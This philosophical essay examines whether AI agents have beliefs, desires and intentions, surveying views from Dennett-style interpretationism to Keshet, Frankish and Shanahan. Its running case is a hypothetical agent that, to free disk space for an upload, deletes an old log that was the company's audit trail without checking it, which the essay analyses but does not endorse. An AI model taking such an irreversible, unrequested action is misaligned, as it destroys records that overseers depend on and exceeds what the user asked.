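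Interpretationists also don't need the attribution to explain everything a system does. People shiver and make slips of the tongue, and we explain those without mentioning what they want. Lederman and Mahowald give the example of a model that reads that Lu is a professor of French history, and then lists teaching and office hours among Lu's activities. If the model adds, without evidence, that Lu teaches at Harvard, it has made that up, but crediting it with the belief still helps us predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge. But if its answers to further questions about Lu kept contradicting each other, the attribution would no longer help us predict anything, and an interpretationist would have to withdraw it.

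### The argument from new names

People who deny that language models have intentions need another explanation of what the models write. The psychologist Alison Gopnik has suggested that they are a cultural technology, like a library or a printing press, which passes on what people have already said. Lederman and Mahowald call their version of this view "bibliotechnism", and they begin by defending it. A photocopied biography of Shakespeare refers to him even though the copier intends nothing, because a chain of causes leads back to an author who meant him. Even new sentences can get their meaning this way. If a simple program replaces the name in "Shakespeare was born in 1564" with "Plato", the resulting sentence is false and perhaps new, but people supplied both the name and the form of the sentence. So a model's ability to write new sentences is not evidence that it means anything by them.

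New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4, a 2023 model, to pick a real historical figure, invent a name for that person and describe their life. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who criticised the French monarchy in a pamphlet, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, though the task required a name that nobody had used for him in the training data. In their second example, a model draws a picture out of text characters, names its parts and then describes the picture using those names. This example is stronger because the parts did not exist until the model drew them.

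According to a standard theory of names, which comes from the philosopher Saul Kripke, introducing a name requires an intention to use it for something. If "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre, then either the model had such an intention or somebody else's intentions did the work. Lederman and Mahowald consider four groups of people whose intentions might be responsible:

- **The people who rated answers during training.** Models that have not had this training also produce text that seems meaningful.
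- **The developers.** A thermometer can report a temperature that nobody has ever thought about, because its maker intended its numbers to stand for temperatures. But one team might build a model to measure how probable sentences are, and another might build the same model as a chatbot. It would be odd if only the second team's model could produce names that refer.
- **The user.** A random process could have generated the same prompt, and the new name would still seem to refer.
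- **The readers.** If readers' interpretations were enough, a sentence that the wind happened to trace in the sand would mean as much as one that a walker wrote there. A more careful theory looks at what readers can learn from the text. That rules out the wind, but not a frog that has evolved to croak something like "rain" only on nights before it rains.

Lederman and Mahowald think "the readers" is the most promising of the four answers, and they don't claim to have refuted it. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* offers another way to resist their argument. It argues that a model's outputs can be meaningful and true even though its uses of names have no link to human chains of communication. One can also deny that "Marion Starlight" refers to anyone, and Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with this. They conclude only that new names are some evidence that models have beliefs, desires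 and intentions, in the undemanding sense that interpretationists give those words.

AI agents often name new things, but most of these cases are weaker evidence than the picture. If the disk agent had saved a copy of the report under a new file name and used that name in its next request, the operating system would have linked the name to the file, whatever anyone intended. With the picture, only the later text links a name to one of its parts. The argument is also limited to one kind of intention, the intention to use a word for a thing. A system could have that intention without intending to upload anything.

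### Whether an agent's behaviour is steady enough

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein are more confident that language models represent the world than that they have the dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require. On most theories, and especially on interpretationism, a system must have both beliefs and desires to have either. To want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true, so a system with no steady pattern of action has neither beliefs nor desires.

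Goldstein and Levinstein don't think it matters that models mostly produce text, since a person who could act only by typing would still have beliefs and desires. They see stronger evidence in the behaviour of coding agents, which break a task into parts, run tests, try again when something fails, and often write out a plan and follow it. They say an interpretationist would naturally describe this behaviour in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions, but they leave the question open.

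Goldstein and Levinstein give three reasons for doubting that current agents have intentions. The first is that the agent's goal comes from the user's prompt. This seems a weak reason, because the administrator's intention to upload the report may also have come from her manager, and it was still hers. Besides, the user didn't ask the agent to make room on the disk. The second is that agents typically start each session with no memory of the last, so they don't build up lasting beliefs. People do, but an intention to upload a report only has to last until the report is uploaded. The third reason is more troubling. The original training text, later fine-tuning, the developer's instructions and the user's request all shape an agent's behaviour, with no clear ranking among them. What looks like one goal may be several tendencies that happen to agree in an ordinary case.

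They consider instability potentially the most serious threat, because a small change in a prompt's wording can change a model's behaviour a great deal. They suggest two replies. Perhaps each session produces a separate agent, so that one instance wants to win at chess and has no interest in poetry, while another wants to write a poem. Or perhaps one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, lies behind all the different behaviour, and the model sometimes writes things it doesn't believe.

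The second reply is risky for an interpretationist. Unless we can say in advance what would please the user, we can fit the goal of pleasing the user to any output, and the explanation tells us no more than saying that an apple falls because it wants to. The first reply works better for the disk agent. If the agent clears a temporary folder instead of the log on one run in five, it has changed its means but is still making room for the upload. The attribution would be doubtful if small changes in wording often led the agent to abandon the upload for no reason. Testing that takes many runs, and the incident report describes only one.

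### States inside the model

Representationalists think a system has an intention only if it contains a state that represents what is to be done and plays the right part in producing behaviour, so behaviour alone is not enough. Goldstein and Levinstein collect five conditions that philosophers have placed on internal representations. The states must carry information about the world, affect what the system does, take part in reasoning of a familiar kind, mirror the structure of what they represent, and be the product of some process of selection.

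One of Goldstein and Levinstein's main examples is Othello-GPT, a small language model that researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. The researchers then trained a separate program to read the state of each of the 64 squares from the model's internal activity, with an error rate of only 1.7%. In another test, they removed from the training data every game that started with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, and the model played games with that opening equally well. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models represent the world and satisfy all five conditions.

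But a representation of the board is like a belief, or like the detective's list in Anscombe's example, because its function is to match the actual board. To have an intention, a model needs a state more like the shopper's list, whose function is to change something. In the AITEC Philosophy Podcast episode *Do Language Models Have Intentions?*, Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, says that beliefs have a descriptive function and intentions a directive one.

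The distinction between predicting an action and intending it is hard to apply to a language model, because the model's predictions about the next token produce that token, whereas a weather forecast has no effect on the weather. A state inside the disk agent that represents the log's deletion could be a forecast that the text will continue that way, or something more like an instruction to delete the log. Either way, the deletion command is likely to follow.

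One way to tell whether a state is predictive or directive is to ask why it is there. On the philosopher Larry Wright's account, a thing's function is the effect that explains its presence, as pumping blood explains why animals have hearts. If training preserved a state because it helped the model match the next words on a web page, its function is to predict. If later training preserved it because it led to completed tasks, it is more plausibly directive. Language models go through both kinds of training, and companies now train them on successful runs with tools, so some states that began as predictions could have acquired a directive function.

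Williams looks for four further marks of human intentions. Intentions can concern the distant future, as when someone intends to retire at 65. They can be abstract, as when someone intends to get a well-paid job without having settled which job or how to get it. They involve commitment, and they guide further planning, much as Bratman described. Williams doesn't treat the five marks as a definition, and he thinks it may be more informative to say which of them a state has than to decide whether it counts as an intention.

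He compares two kinds of state with this list. The first is the function vector, a list of numbers that researchers can extract from a model's activity and that represents a task. For example, a model that reads "rich, poor, young, old, big, small, up" will usually continue with "down", because it has picked up the task of giving opposites from the examples. According to *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2024), the vector triggers a procedure in the model that performs the task, rather than performing the task itself. The second is the output feature, a part of the network that directly raises or lowers the probability of particular tokens. In experiments where a model writes a rhyming couplet, some of these features concern the last word of a line the model has not yet written.

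Williams calls his result "mixed" on PhilPeople, a website where philosophers list their work. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) reports that he finds both kinds of state can be abstract, can concern text at least ten tokens ahead, and plausibly have a directive function in some models. He finds that the states do worse on commitment and planning. A model that has apparently settled on "hat" as its rhyme will often write a line that would also suit "cat", so the rejected word still affects what it does.

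Later work also qualifies the claim about abstraction. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) found that function vectors for the same concept are almost unrelated when one comes from open-ended questions and the other from multiple choice. So a function vector for opposites seems to represent something closer to "give the opposite in this format" than to the general task of giving opposites. But they also found other vectors, which they call concept vectors, that are more stable across formats.

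Friedman and Duede object that we can't determine a state's role by looking inside the model. They point out that people often keep a plan B in mind and carry out plan A in a way that leaves plan B open. An administrator who plans to delete the log might leave the temporary folder alone so that she can clear that instead, and nobody would say that she lacks an intention. So the influence of "cat" might be a sign of weak commitment or of sensible planning, and we can't tell which from the model's internal activity while it writes one couplet. They raise the same problem for beliefs. A lawyer may accept that her client is innocent for the purposes of a trial without believing it, and we find out which by seeing what she does when the circumstances change.

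They support this with an example from research on electric fish, which sense their surroundings through an electric field. Researchers had been studying the fish's responses with signals that covered the whole body. When they watched the fish hunt, they realised that such signals mainly come from other fish, whereas prey produce narrow ones. They then tried narrow signals and discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

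Internal evidence still has value after this objection, but the objection changes what a representationalist has to show about the disk agent. Suppose researchers found a state that appeared when the agent read the file listing and made the deletion command more likely. They would still need to block the deletion to see whether the state helped to produce a search for another file, and complete the upload to see whether the state stopped having any effect. An interpretationist would make the same changes to the agent's circumstances. Both views therefore need behavioural evidence, but interpretationists can do without internal evidence.

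### Agency in degrees

*Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025; working paper, updated July 2026) lists seven capacities that a system can have to different degrees. It describes a system by its profile across all seven, rather than drawing a single line between agents and everything else. A motion-sensitive light switch has hardly any of these capacities, because it only gives a fixed response to a stimulus. A sponge larva cannot plan, but it can swim towards light, avoid immediate threats and find a place on a reef to settle. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and starts itself when there is enough dust is at a similar level. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that the larva and the vacuum cleaner are agents, provided we keep their limits in mind.

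The disk agent's profile is uneven:

| Capacity | Evidence for it in the disk case | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Representing the environment, its own state and its options | The outputs depend on the error message and the file listing | Nothing suggests that it represented the log as the audit trail |
| Having goals and directing resources towards them | The first four passes all serve the upload | The user set the goal |
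| Assigning expected values to its options | The reasoning text mentions that removing the log will free enough space | Nothing shows that it weighed what losing the log might cost |
| Selecting and starting behaviour on some basis | It requested the deletion of a large, old file | Chance affected which file it picked, and the harness had to run the command |
| Planning and monitoring itself | It dealt with the obstacle and went back to the upload | It did not check what the log was |
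| Learning from results that differ from what it expected | After the first upload failed, it looked for large files | The lesson is lost after the session unless someone stores it |
| Doing all this without outside control | Nobody stepped in between the request and the final message | The company's permissions limited what it could do |

In the third row, the probability of 0.7 that the model might give the log's name measures how likely that text is to come next, not how good it would be to delete the log. A model could give a high probability to a command that it would describe as a terrible idea if someone asked. The low score here also seems more useful to the company than any verdict on whether the agent "decided", because it points to a repair, such as making the agent find out what a file is for before requesting its deletion.

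Most of these capacities belong to the model and the harness together. The model could not monitor an upload if the harness did not send back the result. The profile also describes agency rather than intention. The sponge larva is a modest agent, but it makes no plans, so it has little that resembles an intention to settle on a particular reef. The disk agent comes closer to having intentions because it does fairly well on goals and planning. Chai and Railton say that humans still set most of the goals of current AI systems, which are largely free only to form sub-goals and carry out plans. But the incident report is about this kind of freedom, since making room on the disk was a sub-goal and the deletion was a means to it.

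### Arguments from what machines lack

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent, with beliefs, desires and intentions. They start from ordinary observations, such as that it understands when someone asks it for the capital of France. Many people would object that AI systems lack something, such as a body, feelings or any purpose beyond predicting text, but Cappelen and Dever argue that much of this reasoning is fallacious.

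They first object to the claim that a language model is "just" autocomplete. Even if the model completes text, it takes a separate argument to show that it does nothing more. A hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton, and it is also worth a hundred dollars. Millière and Buckner, who don't share their conclusion, find a similar mistake in the argument that, because developers trained models to predict tokens, predicting tokens is all they do. Later training optimises models for other things, and the goal that shaped a system doesn't fully describe what the system does.

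Cappelen and Dever also object to treating an AI system's mistakes as evidence that it has no mind. Children give irrelevant answers and make things up, and adults remember events that never happened, but nobody concludes that they have no beliefs or plans. So the loss of the audit trail is not evidence that the agent lacked intentions, since a careful administrator with the same information might have deleted it too. Successes should be interpreted with the same caution because, as Millière and Buckner note, a model can get the right answer for the wrong reasons, for example because it saw the test questions in training.

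More careful sceptics argue that intention requires some feature that AI systems lack. Cappelen and Dever call such arguments "games of lack" and discuss eight of them, including the lack of a body, of pleasure and displeasure, and of internal models of the world. These arguments depend on the premise that the feature is necessary, which is often as doubtful as the conclusion. Someone who is sure that the system has desires can also infer that either the feature isn't necessary or the system has it.

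According to Friedman and Duede, Cappelen and Dever defend the first of these options for desire with a list of conditions, none of which is essential. A system that wants something typically acts to bring it about, takes pleasure in the prospect, believes that it would be good and notices information that bears on it, but it only has to meet enough of these conditions. The disk agent acted to bring about the upload and responded to the error message that stood in its way, but the record contains no sign that it was pleased when the upload went through. Whether it met enough of the conditions depends on how much weight we give to each, which the list does not settle.

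The case for AI intentions is weakest at its starting point, the ordinary observation that an AI system understood a question. Someone who doubts that the system has intentions will probably also doubt that it understands questions, and will say we observe only that it produced the right answer. But the sceptic then has to explain why the same words from a person would count as understanding, and saying that the system is only a machine does not explain this.

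## The case that selecting an output is not choosing

A sceptic can say that an answer shows understanding in a person but not in an AI system, because the person's words mean something to her, while a model's words mean something only to the people who read them. Philosophers who think this can accept that the disk agent's model produced a deletion command and that the harness ran it, but they deny that the system chose to delete anything.

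In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) uses this thought to argue against holding language models morally responsible. The argument relies on a distinction between two kinds of intentionality, the property of being about something. A state has intrinsic intentionality if it is about something regardless of how anyone else interprets it, and means something to whoever is in that state. A thing has derived intentionality if it is about something only because people made it or interpret it that way. When someone sees a dog in a yard and thinks "There is a dog in the yard", her thought is about the dog, and she would be mistaken if the yard were empty. A thermometer showing 22°C is about the temperature only because people build and read thermometers. Keshet says that if the display is wrong, the thermometer is malfunctioning but isn't mistaken about anything.

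### From responsibility to commitment

Keshet's argument has five steps:

1. Only an agent that can commit itself to what it does can be morally responsible.
2. Such an agent must have intrinsic intentionality and must be able to take its acts as its own.
3. Agency of this kind is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Language models lack intrinsic intentionality and can't take their acts as their own, so they lack this free will.
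5. Therefore, it is inappropriate to hold language models morally responsible.

Keshet connects responsibility with commitment by comparing someone who deliberately deceives with someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. We blame the deceiver because the lie, unlike the seizure, expresses a course of action that he took up and could defend or renounce. Keshet adds that consistent behaviour isn't enough for commitment. Someone who intends to keep a promise understands what she has committed herself to, so she can later recognise whether she kept it and admit that a failure was hers. If her intention were only an observer's interpretation of her behaviour, she would have no point of view from which to do this.

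Many philosophers would accept much of this about people, so the argument depends mainly on the claim about models. Keshet points out that developers train models on which tokens follow which, not on what the words refer to. He cites John Searle, who argued in 1980 that following rules for manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding, and Stevan Harnad, who asked in 1990 how symbols could get meaning if they were connected only to other symbols. He also finds no single point of view from which a model endorses some outputs and disowns others. A model may write that people ought to keep promises and later write a justification for breaking one, and neither can be treated as its settled opinion. He doesn't think a chain of thought changes this, because the model generates the reasoning the same way as its other text.

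Functionalists would object that a mental state is whatever plays the right role in causing behaviour and other mental states, so a machine with the right organisation would have one. Keshet replies that matching a person's inputs and outputs doesn't show that a system's states mean anything to it. However, most functionalists also care about what happens between input and output. If commitment consists of the roles Bratman described, a system whose internal states played those roles would be committed to something. Keshet would have to say what was still missing. If he answered "meaning for the system itself", a functionalist would ask him to explain what that is.

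He is closer to the compatibilists, who hold that people can be free even if earlier causes determine everything they do, as long as those causes make them responsive to reasons. Keshet accepts this and argues that models still fail this test, because statistical correlations govern their outputs. But an output can depend on correlations and also respond to reasons. Suppose the model gives the deletion command a probability of 0.98, and this falls to 0.01 when the file listing labels the log "audit trail, do not delete". Correlations learned in training would then have made its output respond to a good reason for leaving the file alone. Keshet can still say that the model didn't recognise the label as a reason, but that is a different objection, and the role of correlations doesn't support it.

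His conclusion is also about responsibility, and intention may require less. A two-year-old who hides her brother's toy intends to hide it, though few people would hold her morally responsible. But if intentions require intrinsic intentionality, a system without it has no intentions, and the incident report's "decided" is false whatever words follow it. Interpretationists would reject that requirement. Keshet answers that attributing beliefs and desires to a system can help us predict its behaviour without showing that it really has them, but this is the claim interpretationists dispute.

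### How much the sampling matters

A model can give different outputs for the same prompt, which may look like choosing between alternatives. Keshet replies that randomness makes an output unpredictable but doesn't make anyone its author. This is a good reply to the claim that a model is free because its outputs vary. It is less clear that sampling counts against choice, and how much sampling matters depends on the probabilities of the possible outputs.

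Suppose a single token determines whether the third pass produces a command to delete the log or a command to clear the temporary folder. If *p* is the probability of deleting the log, the uncertainty that the random draw has to resolve, measured in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

| How the token is picked | Expected deletions in 100 runs | Uncertainty left to the draw |
|---|---|---|
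| At random, with a probability of 0.98 for the log | 98 | 0.14 bits |
| At random, with a probability of 0.5 for the log | 50 | 1 bit |
| By always taking the most likely token, when that is the log | 100 | None |

When the network gives the log a probability of 0.98, the draw rarely affects the outcome, so explaining the deletion means explaining why the network gave the log such a high probability. At 0.5, the network has narrowed the options to two files, and the draw determines which one is deleted. If someone can't decide between two restaurants and tosses a coin, we would say that she decided to eat out but didn't decide where. Similarly, the most we could say of the agent at 0.5 is that it decided to make room but didn't decide which file to delete.

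The point about randomness doesn't apply when the software always takes the most likely token, because no chance is involved. Keshet lists this method among his sampling strategies, and he presumably wouldn't say that a model run this way makes choices. His reason would have to be that the model lacks intrinsic intentionality and doesn't own its acts.

Operators can also change how much the draw matters without changing the network. The temperature setting, *T*, raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 2, the log's 0.98 becomes about 0.88, and at 0.5 it becomes more than 0.999. Another common method keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability passes a threshold. With a threshold of 0.95, only the log would remain. It would be strange if an operator could stop an output from being a choice by adjusting these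 settings. So if the system chooses anything, it must do so mostly in how the network arrives at its probabilities.

Keshet also writes that developers use sampling only when a model is running, and never in training. He is right about pre-training, in which software compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next in a human text and adjusts the network to make that token more probable. Nothing has to be sampled. But as Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, points out, recent models go through a second stage of training based on feedback from human testers. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model generates outputs, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more probable. If *c* is the prompt and *r(x)* is the score of an output *x*, the aim is to raise the average score

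Σ P(x | c) r(x)

where the sum is over all possible outputs. There are far too many outputs to score, so software samples some of them from the model and learns from those. Keshet's statement is therefore wrong about this kind of training.

The mistake matters because he uses his description of training to argue that models learn only patterns in how people use language. If a developer scores an agent's runs by whether it completed the task, training makes some behaviour more likely because of what earlier runs achieved. This is more like learning from results than imitating text. It doesn't give the model intrinsic intentionality, since the developer chose what to reward. But sceptics need to base their case on where the goals came from, not on sampling.

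### Whether the argument would disqualify brains

As Frankish notes, neural mechanisms of some kind produce our own utterances. When the administrator says that she will delete the log, billions of cells are responding to signals, and none of them understands what a disk is. Someone with a complete record of her brain could describe her as a very complicated mapping from inputs to outputs, perhaps with some randomness. If that description showed that she chose nothing, it would also show that nobody has ever chosen anything, because everyone can be described that way.

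Keshet's best answer is that his objection doesn't rest on the model being a mechanism. He allows that intrinsic intentionality may be physical, and he says free will doesn't depend on indeterminism. A lie and a seizure both happen in a brain, but he treats only the lie as an act for which someone is responsible. On his view, the administrator differs from the model because her thoughts mean something to her and she can treat the deletion as hers. We have plenty of evidence for this. She learned many of her words while seeing and handling things, and next week she can still defend, regret or apologise for the deletion.

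This answer saves the argument, but it means that describing the model's mechanism isn't enough to support the conclusion. Keshet needs separate evidence that models lack meaning and ownership, and his evidence about meaning is mixed. The worry about symbols connected only to other symbols applies better to a model that only chats than to the disk agent, whose command changed a disk and whose later inputs depended on the result. He could reply that those inputs were also text. For models that also process images, he cites studies in which text dominates the output and models describe things that aren't in the picture. These findings suggest that the models' connection to the world is poor, not that it is absent.

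His evidence about ownership is stronger. In a new session, the disk agent has no record of the deletion unless someone stored one, so it can't stand by the deletion or disavow it. If a user told it about the missing log, it could write a sincere-sounding apology, but it might write an equally good one for a log that another system had deleted.

The argument could disqualify brains in another way. Dennett argued that human intentionality is derived too, because natural selection built us, much as engineers build machines. If he was right, nothing has intrinsic intentionality in the sense Keshet needs. Keshet could reply that natural selection explains how our thoughts came to mean something, but that they don't need an outside interpreter the way a thermometer's readings do.

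### The argument from meaning

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have a definite meaning only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and that language models can't have those intentions.

In Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main example, a woman named Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window." She believes it is an animal, but everyone else can see it is a piece of sports equipment and takes her to mean that. They expect most people to judge that Sita said something false. If so, her intention determines what "bat" means here, even though all her listeners take it to mean something else. They extend the point to words in general, because the same marks could belong to countless possible languages. For example, "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English, but in British English it may be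 about a car.

Speakers rarely think about any of this, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye require only implicit intentions, which are connections between a speaker's internal representations and what she says. If a thought about the animal explains why Sita said "bat", then she meant the animal. They argue that models fail even this undemanding test:

- **Tokens.** The software that cuts text into tokens does so for efficiency, and its fragments often don't match units of meaning.
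- **Encoding.** The same vector, or list of numbers, represents "bat" whether the text is about caves or cricket. Networks of the same design also process proteins and brain scans, and nothing in their vectors marks the data as language.
- **Training.** Developers train models to predict tokens, so if a model has an implicit intention, it is to predict the next token.
- **Randomness.** When Sita gives someone directions, she may choose among several wordings, but they all express the same belief. The tokens a model might produce next need not have any message in common, so a model can answer a question truly on one run and falsely on the next.

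The point about encoding is true only of the model's input. Later layers combine each token's vector with information from the text around it, so "bat" gets a different vector in a sentence about caves than in one about cricket. Othello-GPT, whose internal activity tracks the state of the board, is also evidence that a model trained to predict tokens can represent more than tokens. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that vectors, like marks on paper, can be interpreted in many ways. But so can the activity of Sita's neurons. Hattiangadi and Schoubye settle her case by asking which representation explains what she said, and researchers can ask the same about a model.

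The contrast about randomness doesn't fit every output either, because the different strings that would have deleted the same log are much like Sita's wordings.

Other philosophers think that a word's history can give it meaning. In an example from Mandelkern and Linzen, Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. When she repeats this, she says something false about Peano, even though she knows nothing else about him. They argue that a model could refer to Peano in the same way, because it learned the name from a community that uses it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that Lucy must also intend to use the name as others do. They cite Kripke's remark that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark isn't using it to refer to the emperor.

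Hattiangadi and Schoubye also reject the comparison with a photocopier, which Lederman and Mahowald used to explain how a model's text could inherit meaning from the people who wrote its training texts. Suppose a community produced texts with exactly the same patterns as English but wildly different meanings. A model trained on those texts would end up with the same weights and produce the same outputs, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that models respond to patterns and not to meaning. But it is doubtful that such a community could exist. If "bat" meant a kind of soup, people would presumably write about boiling bats and running out of them, and the patterns in their texts would differ from those of English.

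If the argument succeeds, the disk agent's final message, that the report is uploaded, has only what Hattiangadi and Schoubye call ersatz meaning. We treat the words as if a competent speaker had written them, as we might if an ant's trail in the sand happened to spell out a sentence. The message can still be a good way to learn that the report has arrived. But even with no intention to communicate, the agent might have intended the deletion as a way to make room on the disk, just as a dog can intend to get into a cupboard without being able to tell anyone about it.

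### Having something at stake

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, argue that language models lack something even a bacterium has. A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets three conditions for agency:

- **Individuality.** It produces and maintains its own body, including the membrane that separates it from its surroundings.
- **Normativity.** Because it has to keep itself going, sugar is good for it and poison is bad for it, whatever anyone thinks.
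- **Interactional asymmetry.** It is the source of its own behaviour, since it adjusts how it interacts with its surroundings instead of merely drifting.

People also meet these conditions through their habits and interests. The administrator's wish to upload the report is part of a network of plans that help make her who she is.

By contrast, people build and maintain the disk agent's model, and a failed upload does not harm it. Developers set its standards of success by choosing the loss function, the measure of error that training reduces. It also does nothing until someone sends it a prompt. Barandiaran and Almendros grant that adding tools and memory partly changes this, because a system's outputs then help shape its later inputs. In the disk case, for example, the deletion freed the space the second upload needed.

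They therefore distinguish between operations, whose purpose comes from outside, and actions, whose purpose comes from the agent performing them. They use "task" as a neutral word for either. On this view, deleting the log was an action when the administrator did it and an operation when the AI agent did it, though both followed the same steps.

Barandiaran and Almendros note that models can often identify a mistake in their output when asked but don't notice it otherwise, and they take this as evidence that models have no standards of their own. The disk agent is a partial counterexample, since it changed its approach after an error without anyone stepping in. But the harness had to return the error message, and nothing prompted the agent to check what it had deleted.

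Barandiaran and Almendros acknowledge that models easily count as agents on the rival view that having a mind means drawing inferences from representations of the world. Their own conditions also don't seem to be about intention, since a bacterium meets all of them without making plans, and an AI agent might carry out a plan whose success makes no difference to it. Van Lier's milder position, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, is that agents are things that something can be "up to", and that current models are dependent parts of a collaborative agent that includes the user. In the disk case, however, it was not up to the user which file to delete, because nobody asked him.

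### Playing a game or a part

Frankish tries to be as generous to language models as he can. He adopts Dennett's view of belief and desire, and finds that models have a great many beliefs. In one test, he asked ChatGPT where the novelist Balzac was married, whether Balzac was in Rome on his wedding day, and where a fan should go to see the town where the wedding took place. The answers were what we would expect from someone who believed that Balzac was married in Berdychiv. (In another trial, the model said Paris.)

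Desires are harder to attribute to a language model. Dennett attributes to a system the desires it ought to have, given its needs, and Frankish argues that a model has no needs it could meet by informing or advising people. He compares it to a chess computer, which doesn't play for enjoyment or to pass the time, so the simplest interpretation is that it just wants to play chess. Similarly, he says, a language model wants only to play "the chat game", in which the player responds to text with something informative, truthful, relevant and clear. He calls models "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they have many beliefs but hardly any desires.

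If a chess computer can want to play chess without needing to, it is unclear why a model's lack of needs should rule out a desire to help. Frankish appeals to simplicity, since the desire to play the chat game already predicts everything a model writes. He admits that we could interpret people's conversation the same way if we looked only at their words, but we attribute more to people because their words fit with the rest of their behaviour.

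The chat game has no moves outside language, so it doesn't cover deleting a log. When the disk agent's reasoning text mentions removing the log, and the log then disappears, Frankish's reason for attributing more desires to people begins to apply to the agent. One could describe a larger game whose aim is to complete the user's task. Frankish allows for desires that serve the desire to play, so in this larger game the agent could want to make room for the upload, though it would care about the report only for the sake of the game.

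Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, suggest thinking of a model as playing a character. A typical prompt describes a helpful assistant, and the model continues the text as such an assistant would. Within the role-play, we can say that the assistant wants to help and intends to upload the report. Shanahan and colleagues deny that the model literally has these aims, since a different prompt could make it play a saboteur. They also don't think there is a hidden performer with its own aims who chooses between the parts.

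Shanahan and colleagues explain this with the game of 20 questions. A person thinks of an object at the start and answers questions about it. A model asked to do the same may never pick an object, and may just give answers that are consistent with its earlier ones. If a fox, a badger and an otter all fit the answers so far, the model may reveal a fox, then a badger when the user regenerates the reply. Shanahan and colleagues think that the model likewise never settles on a character, and that the text so far only narrows down which characters remain possible.

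We could test the disk agent in a similar way, by returning many times to the moment after the deletion and asking why it deleted the log. If it cited disk space in some replies, a duplicate file in others and a request to tidy up in others, it would probably be making up its reason on the spot. If it cited disk space in nearly all of them, the aim would at least be stable across runs, though a stable explanation can still be wrong. Shanahan and colleagues propose a related test for false statements, in which widely varying answers suggest that the model is making things up.

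Shanahan and colleagues also note that a model playing 20 questions could easily avoid this result by writing down an object in text the user can't see. Many current agents can do the same with a plan. Once "remove the old log, then upload" is in the chain of thought and the harness sends it back to the model, later outputs can follow it, even if nothing had settled the plan before the text appeared. Training may also narrow the range of characters. The account concerns models before reinforcement learning, and Shanahan and colleagues say it is unclear how reinforcement learning affects their distinction between a model and its characters. If training has made one careful assistant appear in nearly every run, it is less obvious that the model has no single set of aims.

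Role play also raises a difficulty about what "playing" means. We say an actor is only playing a poisoner because he has other aims, such as getting paid and going home. If there is no performer behind a model's characters, as Shanahan and colleagues believe, there are no real aims to contrast with the played ones. An interpretationist could conclude that the character itself has the intentions. Shanahan and colleagues concede that the difference between playing an agent and being one matters less once a system can send emails or move money, because the consequences are real.

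A later paper, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), mentions the role-play account as a way to use human terms for models "with a degree of impunity". On this account, the company could write that the AI, in its role as an assistant, decided to delete an old log.

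## A test that separates intended effects from side effects

Even if the disk agent was only playing an assistant, the company might want to know what the assistant was trying to achieve. Some computer scientists think people can test for this without first agreeing whether a language model has a mind. They treat an intention as a relation between an action, the effects the agent expects from it, and the value of those effects to the agent.

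*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) proposes a definition of this kind. Roughly, an agent intends an effect of its action if some other action would be at least as good for the agent were that effect certain to happen anyway. In one of the paper's examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If the insurer were going to pay him regardless, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If a falling tree were about to crush Alice's car regardless, he would still start the fire, so destroying the car was a side effect, even though he knew it would happen.

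### The disk case in numbers

Suppose a fast upload is worth 10 to the disk agent, and the effort of deleting the log subtracts 1, leaving 9. A slow upload that needs no free space is worth 7, so the agent deletes the log.

Suppose an administrator had attached an empty disk that morning, so there was plenty of space whatever the agent did. The agent could then have left the log alone and still uploaded fast, which is worth 10. That is at least as good as 9, so the agent intended to free space.

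Suppose instead that someone had already overwritten the log with random characters. The audit trail would be gone, but the file would take up as much space as before. If the agent left the file alone, it would still have to use the slow route, worth 7, so it would still do better to delete the file. Losing the audit trail was therefore a side effect.

In symbols, an agent that follows a policy π intentionally causes an outcome *O* if there is an alternative policy π̂ for which

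E_π[ΣU] ≤ E_π̂[ΣU with Y fixed as under π in W]

and if removing anything from *Y* or *W* would make this false. The symbols have these meanings:

- **π** is the agent's policy, a rule that gives its action for whatever it observes. Here it is to delete the log and upload fast.
- **π̂** is a policy the agent could have followed instead. Here it is to leave the log alone and upload by the fastest route that the free space allows.
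- **U** stands for the variables that measure how good things are for the agent. Σ adds them up, and E takes the average over chance events, using the agent's own beliefs about what causes what.
- **Y** is the set of outcomes that we imagine as guaranteed. It has to include *O*.
- **W** is the set of circumstances in which the guarantee applies, which has to include the actual ones. If an automatic clean-up empties the disk on some mornings, the agent doesn't intentionally cause the free space on those mornings.

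The formula is true when *Y* contains only the free space (9 ≤ 10) and false when it contains only the loss of the audit trail (9 ≤ 7). When *Y* contains both, the formula is true again (9 ≤ 10), but it stays true if we remove the loss of the audit trail. So that loss was not part of the agent's reason for deleting the log.

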